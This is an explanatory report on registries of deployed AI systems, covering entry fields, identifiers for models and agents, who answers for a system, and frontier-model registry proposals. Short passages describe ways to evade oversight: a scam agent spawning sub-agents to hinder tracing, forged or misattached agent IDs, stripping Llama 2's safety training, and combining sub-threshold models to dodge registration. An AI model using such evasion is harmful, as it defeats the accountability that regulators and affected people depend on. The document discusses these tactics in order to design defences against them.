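# Registries of Deployed AI Systems: What They Should Record, and Whether to Include Operational Status

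## What a registry of AI systems is

A registry of AI systems is an official list of AI systems, the models inside them, or the companies that build them. Each record in the list is called an entry and has a fixed set of fields. A keeper holds the list, and someone has a duty to supply the information and keep it up to date. "Register" means the same as "registry".

Governments have long kept registries in other fields. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries for the most capable AI models and points to American lists of drugs, medical devices and products that contain nuclear material. It traces the first significant AI register to a 2019 order by the mayor of New York City, which covered the algorithmic tools of city agencies. Amsterdam and Helsinki published theirs in September 2020 (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026, *Are Algorithm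 Registers Transparent?*). By the summer of 2026, *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) had gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Listing still lags well behind use. The paper cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, but only three had a mandatory repository of those uses and ten more had a voluntary one.

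### Lists that resemble a registry

McKernon and colleagues want developers to report what they have built to a state registry. They intend the registry to do less than licensing, which they describe as a way to decide who may do something at all before a product reaches the market, with a means of taking the product off the market afterwards.

Governments sometimes make registration a legal condition of offering an AI service. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares China's filing system with the British register of public-sector algorithms. Both countries call registration mandatory. A company that offers a public-facing AI service in China without a filing number breaks the law, but a British department that fails to register a tool can keep using it without formal penalty.

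An internal inventory is a list that an organisation keeps for its own managers, and outsiders have no right to see it or demand corrections. A list called a register may work mainly as an internal inventory. By its own description, Germany's federal "marketplace of AI opportunities" (Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten) is a central transparency register, but agencies join it voluntarily, and Peljto and colleagues judge that it mainly helps agencies share knowledge with one another. Such lists are still useful. In a Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen (2024), which Peljto and colleagues review, having to register a system made civil servants think about whether they could justify the system and what its legal basis was.

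A model card is a developer's own description of a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the format. Its nine headings include intended use, training data, ethical considerations, and caveats, according to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024). An engineer will usually learn more about a model from its card than from a register entry, but will not learn from the card which welfare office uses the model. A link from the entry to the card would give readers both. Peljto and colleagues found no field for such a link in either of the two most developed European standards for registers.

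Outside observers also compile catalogues from whatever information they can find. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, with 45 fields for each. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were worst on safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. They gave the companies four weeks to submit corrections, but only four of the 30 replied in substance. A registrar with legal authority could have required the companies to answer.

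### Model, system, deployment, agent

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a city's welfare office a tool that reads applications for housing benefit, scores them and flags some for a closer check. The tool uses a language model that the company rents from an AI laboratory.

People often use "model" and "system" as if they were the same thing, and so do many official documents. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the border between the terms unclear. They propose a practical test for today's neural networks:

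- An **AI model** is a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture, the design by which a computer uses those numbers to turn an input into an output.
- An **AI system** is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that ties the parts together.

By this test, the laboratory's model is one component of the benefits tool. The system also includes the standing instructions the company wrote for the model and any database of benefit rules the tool consults. EU law makes much the same distinction. The European Commission, quoting the preamble to the EU's AI Act, explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

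The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as the person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The software company is therefore the provider of the benefits tool, the laboratory the provider of the model, and the welfare office the deployer.

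A deployment is one deployer's use of a system for a particular purpose. If two cities buy the same tool, there are two deployments of one system. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for a smaller unit, the instance, which is a single running copy of a system. It compares these identifiers to aircraft tail numbers.

An agent is a system that acts over many steps with little supervision. EU law has no separate category for agents, and the Commission treats them as AI systems that typically contain a general-purpose model. Staufer and colleagues required four properties before they would list a product as an agent:

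- It works with minimal human oversight.
- It breaks a broad goal into smaller ones. In practice they looked for at least three uses of software tools in a row without human help.
- It changes things in its environment, which for them meant that it could write to a computer as well as read from it.
- It copes with vague instructions and new tasks.

The benefits tool fails this test because it only scores applications. A version that also wrote to employers, searched other databases and suspended payments would come much closer to passing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that identifiers matter more for agents than for other systems because agents take actions in the world, and that after an incident, an identifier could help people work out which agent did the damage and intervene against only that agent.

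### One entry from creation to closure

When the benefits tool goes live in March 2024, the welfare office files a registry entry. The entry contains an identification number, the tool's name and purpose, its provider and deployer, the start date, and a line on how officials check the tool's work.

In November the company swaps in a newer language model, and the office also begins to use the tool for disability benefit. Somebody has to decide whether either change requires an update to the registry entry. According to Pi and colleagues, British guidance says that an organisation should update its entry after changes such as a pilot moving into full production, new training data, or a change in the process around the tool. But it leaves the judgement to the organisation and sets no deadline. China gives providers ten working days to report changes to the information they filed.

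In 2025 a larger firm buys the product and becomes its provider, though the code stays the same. The entry now needs the buyer's name and the date of the sale. It should also keep the seller's name, because a claimant whom the tool wrongly flagged in 2024 may need to know who was responsible for it then. Lorenz (2025) sets out a plan for a German national register, which Peljto and colleagues turned into an audit checklist. The plan would put a time stamp and a version on all the data in the register, which would preserve this kind of history.

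In June 2026 the welfare office switches the tool off. This ends the office's deployment, although other cities still use the system. The office adds a closing date to the entry. Deleting the entry would be a mistake, because people can still appeal old decisions that the tool helped to make.

The record can go wrong in three separate ways along this path.

**Coverage** is the share of the things that belong on a register that have an entry there. If the second city starts using the tool and files nothing, coverage falls, even if every existing entry is perfect. Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Some of them may have had nothing to register, but a reader can't tell from the register alone. Measuring coverage therefore requires finding the missing systems some other way.

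**Correctness** is whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. Suppose the welfare office wrote in March 2024 that an official reads every flagged application, when staff actually read one in five. That entry was wrong from the start, and promptly updating the other fields would not correct it.

**Currency** is whether an entry is still true now. If nobody records the June 2026 closure, an entry that was accurate for two years goes out of date. Pi and colleagues found a real case in the British register. In 2022, two police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, published an entry for a tool to grade the risk of domestic abuse and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the entry did not include the assessment or mention a change of plan. The forces had put the tool on hold, but readers could learn this only from other sources.

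### Four uses, and the fields they need

People consult registries for different reasons, and a field that is vital for one purpose may be useless for another.

| Use | Typical question | Fields it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the responsible party | Who answers for this system, and who did last year? | Identifier; legal names and contact details of provider and deployer; dates of any handover |
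| Enforcing rules | Which rules apply here, and has the party met them? | Purpose; the feature that triggers the rule, such as risk class or training compute; version; assessments and their dates |
| Informing the public | Did software play a part in my case, and what can I do about it? | Plain description; role in the decision; data; human review; route of appeal |
| Counting what exists | How many systems of this kind are in use, and where? | Identifier; type; sector; place; start date; current status and its date |

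Finding the responsible party is the oldest of these uses. McKernon and colleagues give the basic example of company registration, which requires a company to name an agent who can accept legal papers, so that anyone with a claim knows where to send them. A registry needs few fields for this, but they must be current. After the sale in 2025, a claimant relying on an entry that still listed only the seller would contact the wrong firm.

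Enforcement needs more, because a regulator must first work out which systems a rule covers. A rule for models above some level of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them) is hard to apply if nobody has to report the figure. The regulator also needs a way to check what companies report. Even in China, where companies submit security self-assessments and large models are tested, Pi and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the authorities can verify it all in practice.

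The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* justifies publication by the public's democratic right to information. But registers most often leave out the fields that would help the public most. Every register that Das and Guha compared gives the system's name and the responsible organisation, and 14 have a field for the system's life-cycle stage. Only one, the US federal inventory, has a field for how to appeal. Two have a field for risks, and two have one for the legal basis. Someone refused housing benefit could typically learn that the tool exists and who runs it, but little about how to appeal.

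A registry can be used to count systems even if its entries contain little information. The public part of China's register lists little more than names, categories and purposes, but Pi and colleagues used it to show that 3,787 entities had registered 5,822 algorithms by November 2025. Of those entities, 76% had registered just one algorithm, and about two thirds of the entries were generative AI services. Counting the systems in use also requires a status field. Without one, the benefits tool would still be counted long after June 2026.

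A registry also needs good coverage, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Das and Guha compared the 1,507 records in the Dutch national register with the 168 Dutch records in a European repository, and could confirm only nine systems that appeared in both. Their strict matching will have missed some pairs, and the two lists may use different definitions of what to include. Even so, the small overlap is a reason not to treat either list as complete, and Das and Guha give the same warning about AI registers in general.

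Adding fields for every use can leave a registry less complete. The US inventory covers 21 of the 23 kinds of information that Das and Guha tracked, but its fields were only 55% complete on average, while Singapore's register covers eight and had all of them filled in. Das and Guha distinguish fields that the keeper never asked for from fields that the organisation left blank, since a new form would fix only the first problem. They suggest a small common core (an identifier, the responsible organisation, the life-cycle stage and the date of the last update), with further modules on topics such as risk, procurement and appeals.

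### The kinds of register that exist

Public-sector lists cover the AI that government bodies use themselves. The OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) mapped 83 repositories of public algorithms worldwide, and the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced another with more than 400 systems. Market-wide databases cover products that companies offer. China's filing system covers public-facing services, and the EU database is meant to cover systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Registers of frontier developers, such as New York's, list the companies that develop frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability.

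## What one entry identifies, and who answers for it

The designers of a registry have to decide whether each entry covers a company, a model, a product, one use of a product, or a single running copy. This choice, called the unit of registration, determines what a reader can look up. For the benefits tool, the registry could have one entry for the AI laboratory or a separate entry for every city that uses the tool to score housing claims.

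### Choosing the unit

| One entry for each | A reader can find out | A reader cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which companies build AI, and how to contact them | What each has built, and who uses it |
| Model | How the developer trained and tested it | What people use it for |
| Model family | Which models share an origin | How one version differs from another |
| System | Which product is on offer, for what purpose and from whom | Which organisations use it and, in some registers, which model it contains |
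| Use | Which office uses the system, and for which decisions | How many other offices rely on the same product, unless the entries link to each other |
| Agent | Which running copy did something | What kind of system it was, unless the record points to one |

A register of developers is short and changes slowly, so it is easy to maintain. It suits a regulator who mainly wants to know whom to contact. But the AI laboratory's entry would be the same whether its models served one welfare office or ten thousand.

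Entries for models suit rules that depend on how a developer trained a model or what the model can do. Developers often release several related models together, for instance in different sizes, and a register can record them as a family in one entry, as McKernon and colleagues would. This saves paperwork but makes the models harder to tell apart. If only the smallest model has a dangerous fault, the entry may not show which model to avoid.

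Each entry in the EU database covers one AI system. *AICat* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2025) found that, under the registration rules of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, an entry need not name the model inside the system. The developer of a general-purpose model must give information about it to companies that build on it, but nobody has to put that information in the database. If researchers found that the laboratory's model scored disabled applicants unfairly, a regulator could not search the database for every product that contained the model. *AICat* proposes a machine-readable format for catalogues of AI systems that includes a field for the model each system uses.

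A register can also give each use its own entry. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) takes this approach, counting two deployments of one model for different purposes as two systems. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Under its rule, the welfare office would probably need a second entry when it began to use the tool for disability benefit. This would help claimants, because the data and the route of appeal may differ between the two benefits. But the register would grow quickly, and unless its entries were linked, it would not show that forty cities depended on one supplier.

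Physical machines are easier to register one by one than software. A development area in Beijing requires a 29-digit code for every humanoid robot, to trace it from "birth" to "retirement", according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). A robot remains one object, but anyone with the files can copy software in seconds, and two copies with different instructions may behave quite differently.

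### What an identifier has to do

Product names are poor identifiers, since companies change them and two companies may choose the same one. A registry therefore needs to assign each entry a unique identifier. Ideally it would also be unique across registers, because a shared identifier would have made it much easier for Das and Guha to match Dutch records between two lists.

The identifier must also stay valid when the system changes, so it should not contain facts that may stop being true. The sample identifier in Reilly's draft, "asr:acme:support-triage-01", includes a company's name and a task. If Acme sold the system, or the buyer gave it other work, the identifier would mislead readers. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, avoids this problem by using a fixed prefix and sixteen digits.

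A keeper should never reassign a retired identifier. A claimant who appeals in 2027 may have a 2024 letter that cites the benefits tool's number, and would find the wrong system if that number now belonged to another product. Security researchers have shown that outsiders can take over abandoned names in model repositories, so that software still using the old name downloads the newcomer's files. Reilly's draft forbids the keeper from deleting or altering a published entry. Corrections go into a new record, and the old one stays in the chain.

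Finally, identifiers should link a model to the systems built on it. The benefits tool's entry would include the identifier of the laboratory's model, and searching for that identifier would return every registered product that uses the model.

**A silent update.** The laboratory replaces its model with a retrained one and keeps the same name. The software company may not notice, and the welfare office almost certainly won't. This worry is realistic. *IDs for AI Systems* reports that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, the public document that describes it. A company that holds a model's files can compute a digest from them, a short string that changes if the files change. A company that rents access to a model cannot do this, because it does not have the files. Under Reilly's draft, an entry gives the model's version or digest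 only "as known to the operator", and here the operator knows very little. The laboratory therefore has to be responsible for announcing new versions.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Because this can change the model's behaviour, *IDs for AI Systems* would give the fine-tuned version a new system identifier with a link to the original's. The new identifier would keep people from mistaking safety tests of the original for tests of the copy, and the link would let someone who found a flaw in the original trace it to the copies.

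In November 2024 the software company put a newer language model into the benefits tool. *IDs for AI Systems* would change the system identifier, because it counts ChatGPT running on GPT-4 as a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Reilly's draft has a stable identifier and a separate type of record for revisions, so the tool could keep its number. A stable number is better for claimants, who have no reason to know that the model changed, but an engineer tracing a fault needs to tell the two versions apart. A registry can serve both by keeping one number for the tool, adding a version number at each change, and recording the dates when each model was in use.

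**Many agents from one model.** In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted about 1,200 agents in a single OpenAI incident. Registering each one separately would have been impractical, since such agents may exist only for hours. But if they all shared one identifier, an investigator could not tell which agent did what. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests an identifier in two parts, one shared by all copies of a system and one unique to each copy. A registry would then need to hold only the shared part, and the company running the agents could generate the other part and keep it in its logs.

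### IDs for individual agents

An agent's ID would do a different job from a registry entry. The entry stays in one place for people to look up, while the ID travels with the agent, so that a bank or a website can check what it is dealing with. *IDs for AI Systems* describes an ID as a container for an identifier and any useful information about one instance, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. It suggests starting with three items:

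- the system card
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the IDs of any agents that created this agent, and of any that it created

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* would also let an ID carry certificates. An auditor, for example, could vouch for the tools an agent can use or for how much it may do without human approval. An ID could also point to a person or company behind the agent. The paper calls this identity binding, which means checking who the person or company is, then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when someone had grounds for legal action.

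The links between agents matter most when one agent delegates work to others. In a scenario from *IDs for AI Systems*, a user sets up an agent to make scam telephone calls, and it creates sub-agents through several different AI companies. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and then to the user. The paper notes that police could also trace the calls through internet addresses, so IDs might only save time. A scammer could also choose AI companies that issue no IDs, unless the telephone service refused calls without one.

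An ID is of little use if anyone can fake it. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures already protect ordinary web traffic against the first two attacks, and existing standards for proving where a piece of content came from could help with the third. None of these measures ensures that the ID's contents are true, so a company can sign an ID and deliver it intact even if it has linked the ID to the wrong system card.

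*IDs for AI Systems* assigns the job of issuing IDs to the company that runs the AI for its users, such as OpenAI or Microsoft. (The paper calls this company the deployer, but in EU terms it would usually be a provider.) The company can generate an ID whenever a user opens a new chat, but a user can hide the link between two agents from the company by copying one agent's conversation into the other by hand. People who run a model on their own computers have no company to issue an ID. For them, the paper points to Let's Encrypt, a service that automates the certificates websites need for secure connections, and leaves the details to later work.

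Outside certifiers would not necessarily be more reliable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which sold privacy seals to websites and often did not do the checks it claimed to do. One analysis found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

By late 2026 several standards bodies and governments had taken up agent identity, but they had not agreed on which unit to identify. Flanagan (2026) recounts in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that two working groups at the IETF's San Francisco meeting discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running instance of it. Individual authors have sent the IETF competing drafts. Sharif defines an agent's identity as a non-transferable credential for one specific instance. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes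 a federated registry of durable identities, but neither draft is a standard.

In a 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked what information an agent's identity must include and whether that information should be fixed or change with each task. The paper covered agents inside organisations but not outside agents from untrusted sources, which are the harder case. NIST received more than 600 responses and in October 2026 published ten design principles that also cover consumer uses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as having its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards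 and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.

China has gone further in issuing codes. In July 2026 it released seven national guidance standards for connecting agents, including one on identity codes and one on identity management, and agents in key industries received more than 2,000 codes at the launch (Lin and Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*). China's plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for standards on agent identifiers. The plan does not yet explain how anyone will authenticate an agent or establish its authority to act for a user, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

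Estonia's plan to give AI agents their own ID codes is mainly meant to let users limit what an agent may do. Today, an agent that deals with Estonia's digital services has to act under its user's full digital identity. Under a proposal that the prime minister approved in June 2026, the agent would have its own code, and the user could, for example, allow it only to view data, or to make payments up to a set limit (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026).

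*Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open whether there should be a registry of certain agent IDs. Privacy is a good reason to keep any such registry small. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping from their employer. Anyone who could link that agent's dealings with the airline to its other tasks would learn far more about the person than a list of visited websites reveals. A public registry with an entry for every agent would make such links easier to find, but a registry of systems would not, because it need not mention users.

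### Who answers for a system

An agent cannot pay damages or answer a regulator's letter, so every identifier has to lead to a person or organisation. Estonia's plan to give agents their own codes would not change this. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, describes the plan as an extension of the country's existing system for delegating authority and rejects headlines about legal rights for bots. The Croatian outlet Bug.hr noted, in *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente*, that the prime minister had not explained who would be liable when an agent with its own code made a mistake.

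Ordinary software has the same difficulty, because several parties can have a claim to be "the company behind it". Suppose that the city with the benefits tool is in the EU and the software company is in Canada. Five different parties might then stand behind one system:

- The **owner** is an investment fund that holds all the software company's shares. "Owner" can also mean whoever holds the rights to the code, so a registry that uses the word has to define it.
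- The **developer** is a contractor in Poland that wrote the code.
- The **provider** is still the software company, although it did not write the code.
- The **deployer** is the welfare office.
- The **authorised representative** is a firm in Dublin that has accepted a written mandate to carry out the provider's legal duties in the EU.

The AI laboratory is a sixth party, as provider of the model inside the tool.

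A registry that names only the software company or only the welfare office will send some people to the wrong one. The company can explain how the tool calculates a score, but only the welfare office knows whether an official read the application afterwards. It makes sense for each party to report the facts it controls. The EU database partly follows this principle, with separate forms for high-risk systems, systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk, and deployers. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that the provider or its authorised representative registers the system, but only deployers that are public bodies have to register their use. A private bank that used a high-risk tool to score borrowers would not need to register as its deployer.

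Under the AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. If the welfare office had the tool rebuilt to make decisions on its own, the old entry could name the wrong provider, even without a sale.

A named contact within an organisation soon goes out of date. Reilly's draft instead has a field for the accountable role, such as head of housing benefit, which outlasts the person who holds it. This field is hidden from the public by default, so a claimant would see only the organisation's identifier.

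### Three hard cases

**The company is sold.** The larger firm in the 2025 sale bought only the benefits tool. If it had bought the software company's shares instead, the company would still exist and be the provider, under the same company number, and the entry would remain accurate. But the people who decide how much to spend on fixing the tool would answer to the larger firm. A field for the parent company, with a date, would show this change.

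A sale of the product alone creates a different risk, which is that nobody reports the sale. The seller has lost interest, and the buyer may not know the entry exists. A registry could keep the seller responsible for the entry until the buyer formally accepts it, which would give the seller a strong reason to make sure the buyer does.

**The company dissolves.** Suppose the software company goes bankrupt in 2027 and nobody buys the tool. A dissolved company cannot update its entry, and a regulator cannot fine it. The Dublin firm's mandate would normally end with the company that gave it. Other cities may keep using the tool for years with nobody to repair it. Space law largely avoids this problem by tying each satellite to a "State of registry", because states rarely dissolve.

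An AI registry has weaker remedies. It could require a company that is winding up to name a successor, or at least to hand over its technical documents. If there is no successor, the registry's keeper can mark the entry as having no provider and alert the deployers. The keeper can alert them only if the registry lists them, which is a practical reason to register uses as well as products. Each welfare office still answers for its own decisions, so it needs to know that no one will correct the next fault.

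**Strangers run an open-weight model.** An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. If the laboratory had published its model this way, it could still fairly answer, as the developer, for the description of what it released. But it would not know who had downloaded the model, and it could not switch the copies off or tell a registry how many were running.

In some of these cases, someone is still responsible for the system. If a city downloaded the model and built its own benefits tool, the city would be both provider and deployer of the new system, and a registry could require an entry that linked to the original model. A hobbyist who uses the model to sort family photographs is not a deployer under EU law, and there is little reason to register that use.

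Copies that act on other people while their operators stay hidden are the most difficult, because a registration duty can't be enforced against an operator nobody can find. The remaining option is to check agents when they try to do something consequential. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that services which move large sums of money or contact people could ask for an ID at that point. It also recommends that agents without an ID should still have access, perhaps with a limit on their number of requests, so an anonymous operator would be slowed down but not shut out.

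## What to record about capabilities: proposals for frontier models

A regulator may know a model's name and developer but not what the model can do. This is a small problem for the benefits tool, which has only one purpose. But the language model inside it can also write software, answer chemistry questions and do things its developer never tested, so a line in a "purpose" field will not describe it. Two proposals, from 2023 and 2024, set out what a register of such models should record.

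### A confidential national registry

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who has advised OpenAI on policy, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They proposed that each country keep a registry of large generative models. Developers would have to report confidentially a model's size, how they trained it, what data they used and what capabilities they knew it had. They would not hand over the model's files or the training data itself.

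The threshold would be slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. In the United States, the registry could start in a secure office at the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, perhaps without new legislation. Officials could use it to enforce export controls and limits on biological weapons work, and they would gain expertise by running it.

A developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would at least lose its registration. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

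Hadfield and colleagues also expected noncompliance to be a useful warning sign. Most companies that complied would mean no harm, so one that avoided such a light duty would deserve a closer look. But officials would first have to find that company.

### The full design of 2024

McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield as a co-author, worked the idea out in detail. A developer would report the following:

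| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal and trade names; company or tax number; legal structure; address; contacts, including one for emergencies |
| Model | Name of the model family; a unique name for each version; status; date of deployment |
| Openness | Licence; whether users can get the weights (the trained parameters), the training data or the source code |
| Size | Total parameters; average number active during use |
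| Computation | Operations used in training, including retraining and fine-tuning |
| Training data | Amount; types, chosen from a list |
| Architecture | General type; number and kinds of layers; any external memory; kinds of input and output; major innovations |
| Hardware | Total speed of the computing clusters; whether the model runs on the developer's premises or in the cloud, and whose cloud |
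| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data, source code and personal information |
| Evaluations | Which tests the developer ran, how, and with what results; known risks and planned remedies |
| Functions | A few plain sentences on what the model does; major alternative uses; links to documentation |
| Monitoring | Which safety indicators the developer tracks after release; what triggers a response, and what the response is; how it reviews these practices |

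They recommend less strongly that developers also report the number and make of their chips. Revenue, ownership and major clients are optional. They leave out the sources of training data, which companies guard closely, and the locations of data centres, which could become targets for attack.

A model would need an entry if it met any one of four conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic, abbreviated FLOP).
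- Its training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens, the small pieces into which developers cut text and other data.
- It had at least 10¹² parameters active during use.
- Its training used at least 10²³ operations, and either its data came mainly from a dangerous field or tests had shown that it made dangerous work in that field easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and AI that copies or improves itself.

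The authors chose these figures to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and to catch the next generation.

The developer would register a model before giving the public access to it. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline, since American drug companies must register before clinical trials and pesticide makers before manufacture. They decided against it for now because developers abandon many models and cannot report test results for an unfinished one. They accept that a model could do harm before release, for example if someone stole it. A company would not have to register a model it used only internally.

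A developer could usually add a later version to a registered family by submitting only its name. A full new submission would be required only if the version exceeded the family's previous best by about 20% in size, computation, data or a specific dangerous ability, or if it came out perhaps three years or more after the first registration. Another rule requires a new family for any model deployed more than two years after the first registration, which seems to make the three-year rule redundant. To discourage developers from putting all their models in one family, any legal duty that the strongest model triggered would apply to the whole family.

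Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Those that broke the rules would face fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, or fixed daily fines. But the main pressure would come from customers, because any business using a model above the threshold would have to check that the developer had registered it, much as American employers check that a new employee may legally work. The registry would provide a public search page, and developers could display a certificate.

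The software company behind the benefits tool would therefore have to look up the laboratory's model. If it found no entry, either the laboratory had broken the law or the model was too small to qualify. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to settle such doubts by giving large customers a guarantee.

### Status and retirement

The detailed list of basic information in the 2024 proposal includes the "status of an AI model version", with "on the market" and "recalled/no longer on the market" as examples. The proposal's summary lists no field for whether a model is still in use.

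The proposal lacks the other provisions needed to record a model's retirement. It has a field for the date of deployment but none for the date of withdrawal. Developers are not required to report a withdrawal when it happens, so it might not be recorded until the next review, up to six months later. The proposal has no rule for closing an entry or for keeping one after a model is withdrawn. It also gives recall and ordinary retirement as a single example, although customers would need to react much faster to a recall.

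Status would also be confidential. The public search page would confirm only that a developer had registered a model. The software company could find the laboratory's model on the list without learning that the laboratory had recalled that version the week before.

### Five ways to describe what a model can do

**Parameters** measure a model's size. The GPT-3 family ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and larger models have generally been more capable. The total is misleading for "sparse" models, which use only a small part of their parameters at a time and can be less capable than much smaller models that use all of theirs. McKernon and colleagues therefore also ask for the number of active parameters, though they acknowledge that few researchers have studied that measure.

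**Training computation** appeals to regulators for several reasons, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and companies that use a lot of it have money to spend on compliance.

They recommend that developers calculate the figure in two ways, from the hardware and from the model. If 20,000 chips run for 100 days and each averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. For the model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 29 trillion tokens also comes to about 7 × 10²⁵. If the developer had declared only 10 trillion tokens, the second method would give 2.4 × 10²⁵, and an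 inspector would have reason to ask about the difference. At 7 × 10²⁵, this hypothetical model would be well over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below all three of McKernon and colleagues' general thresholds.

The amount of computation used to train a model predicts its general ability better than its particular skills. Erben and colleagues show data on 231 language models in which larger training runs produced better predictions of the next piece of text. They also report that computation does not reliably predict how well a model will do on any single task. A regulator worried about cyberattacks could tell from a model's training computation that it was powerful, but not whether it could break into a bank's computer systems.

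**Training data** can be described by amount or by type. GPT-3, for example, was trained on 499 billion tokens. The amount doesn't indicate quality, and the type is often more informative. A model trained on genetic sequences raises different questions from one trained on novels. McKernon and colleagues (2024), who included Hadfield, did not ask for the data's sources, but Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) includes them among the things developers would disclose.

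**Evaluation results** come closest to what a regulator wants to know. McKernon and colleagues distinguish tests of what a model can do, whether it could cause harm, whether attackers could break into it, and whether its goals match those of its users. Their registry would require developers to report the tests they ran but not to run any particular test, because McKernon and colleagues thought the science was too immature. As a result, two entries might not be comparable, and a developer that tested less would have less to disclose.

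The public may also take a passed test as proof that a model is safe, even though the test looked only for specific dangers. Later changes to the model can invalidate the result. For example, researchers easily removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 to create a model called BadLlama.

**A plain statement of functions** is the easiest field to read, but developers can fill it with uninformative answers more easily than any other. McKernon and colleagues offer the example "This model generates strings of text based on prompts", which is true of every language model. They also ask for major alternative uses, which is more helpful because developers often discover unexpected abilities during testing.

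### Is training computation still a good threshold?

The case for computation thresholds has weakened since 2024, partly because developers keep finding more efficient methods. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. If it halved every eight months, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations to train in September 2024 would take about an eighth as many by September 2026, and would no longer need an entry.

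Developers have also shifted effort to later stages. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model after the main phase of training, to improve its reasoning. Models such as OpenAI's o1 also do more computation while they answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra computation could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. But many techniques stop helping after a point, so a model as old as GPT-4 could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. The paper suggests keeping the limit of 10²⁶ and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning.

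A developer could also avoid the threshold on purpose. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of building several models below the limit and combining their outputs.

Few of these critics would drop the thresholds altogether. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls them useful as a first screen but insufficient on their own. Erben and colleagues would use them only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year and raising it to 10²⁶, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

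A regulator has reason to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but also to raise it if its staff is small. The choice depends on the registry's purpose. A regulator that wants to follow the newest models can let the threshold rise with the largest training runs, but one that wants to find every model with a certain dangerous ability must lower it as models need less compute to gain that ability.

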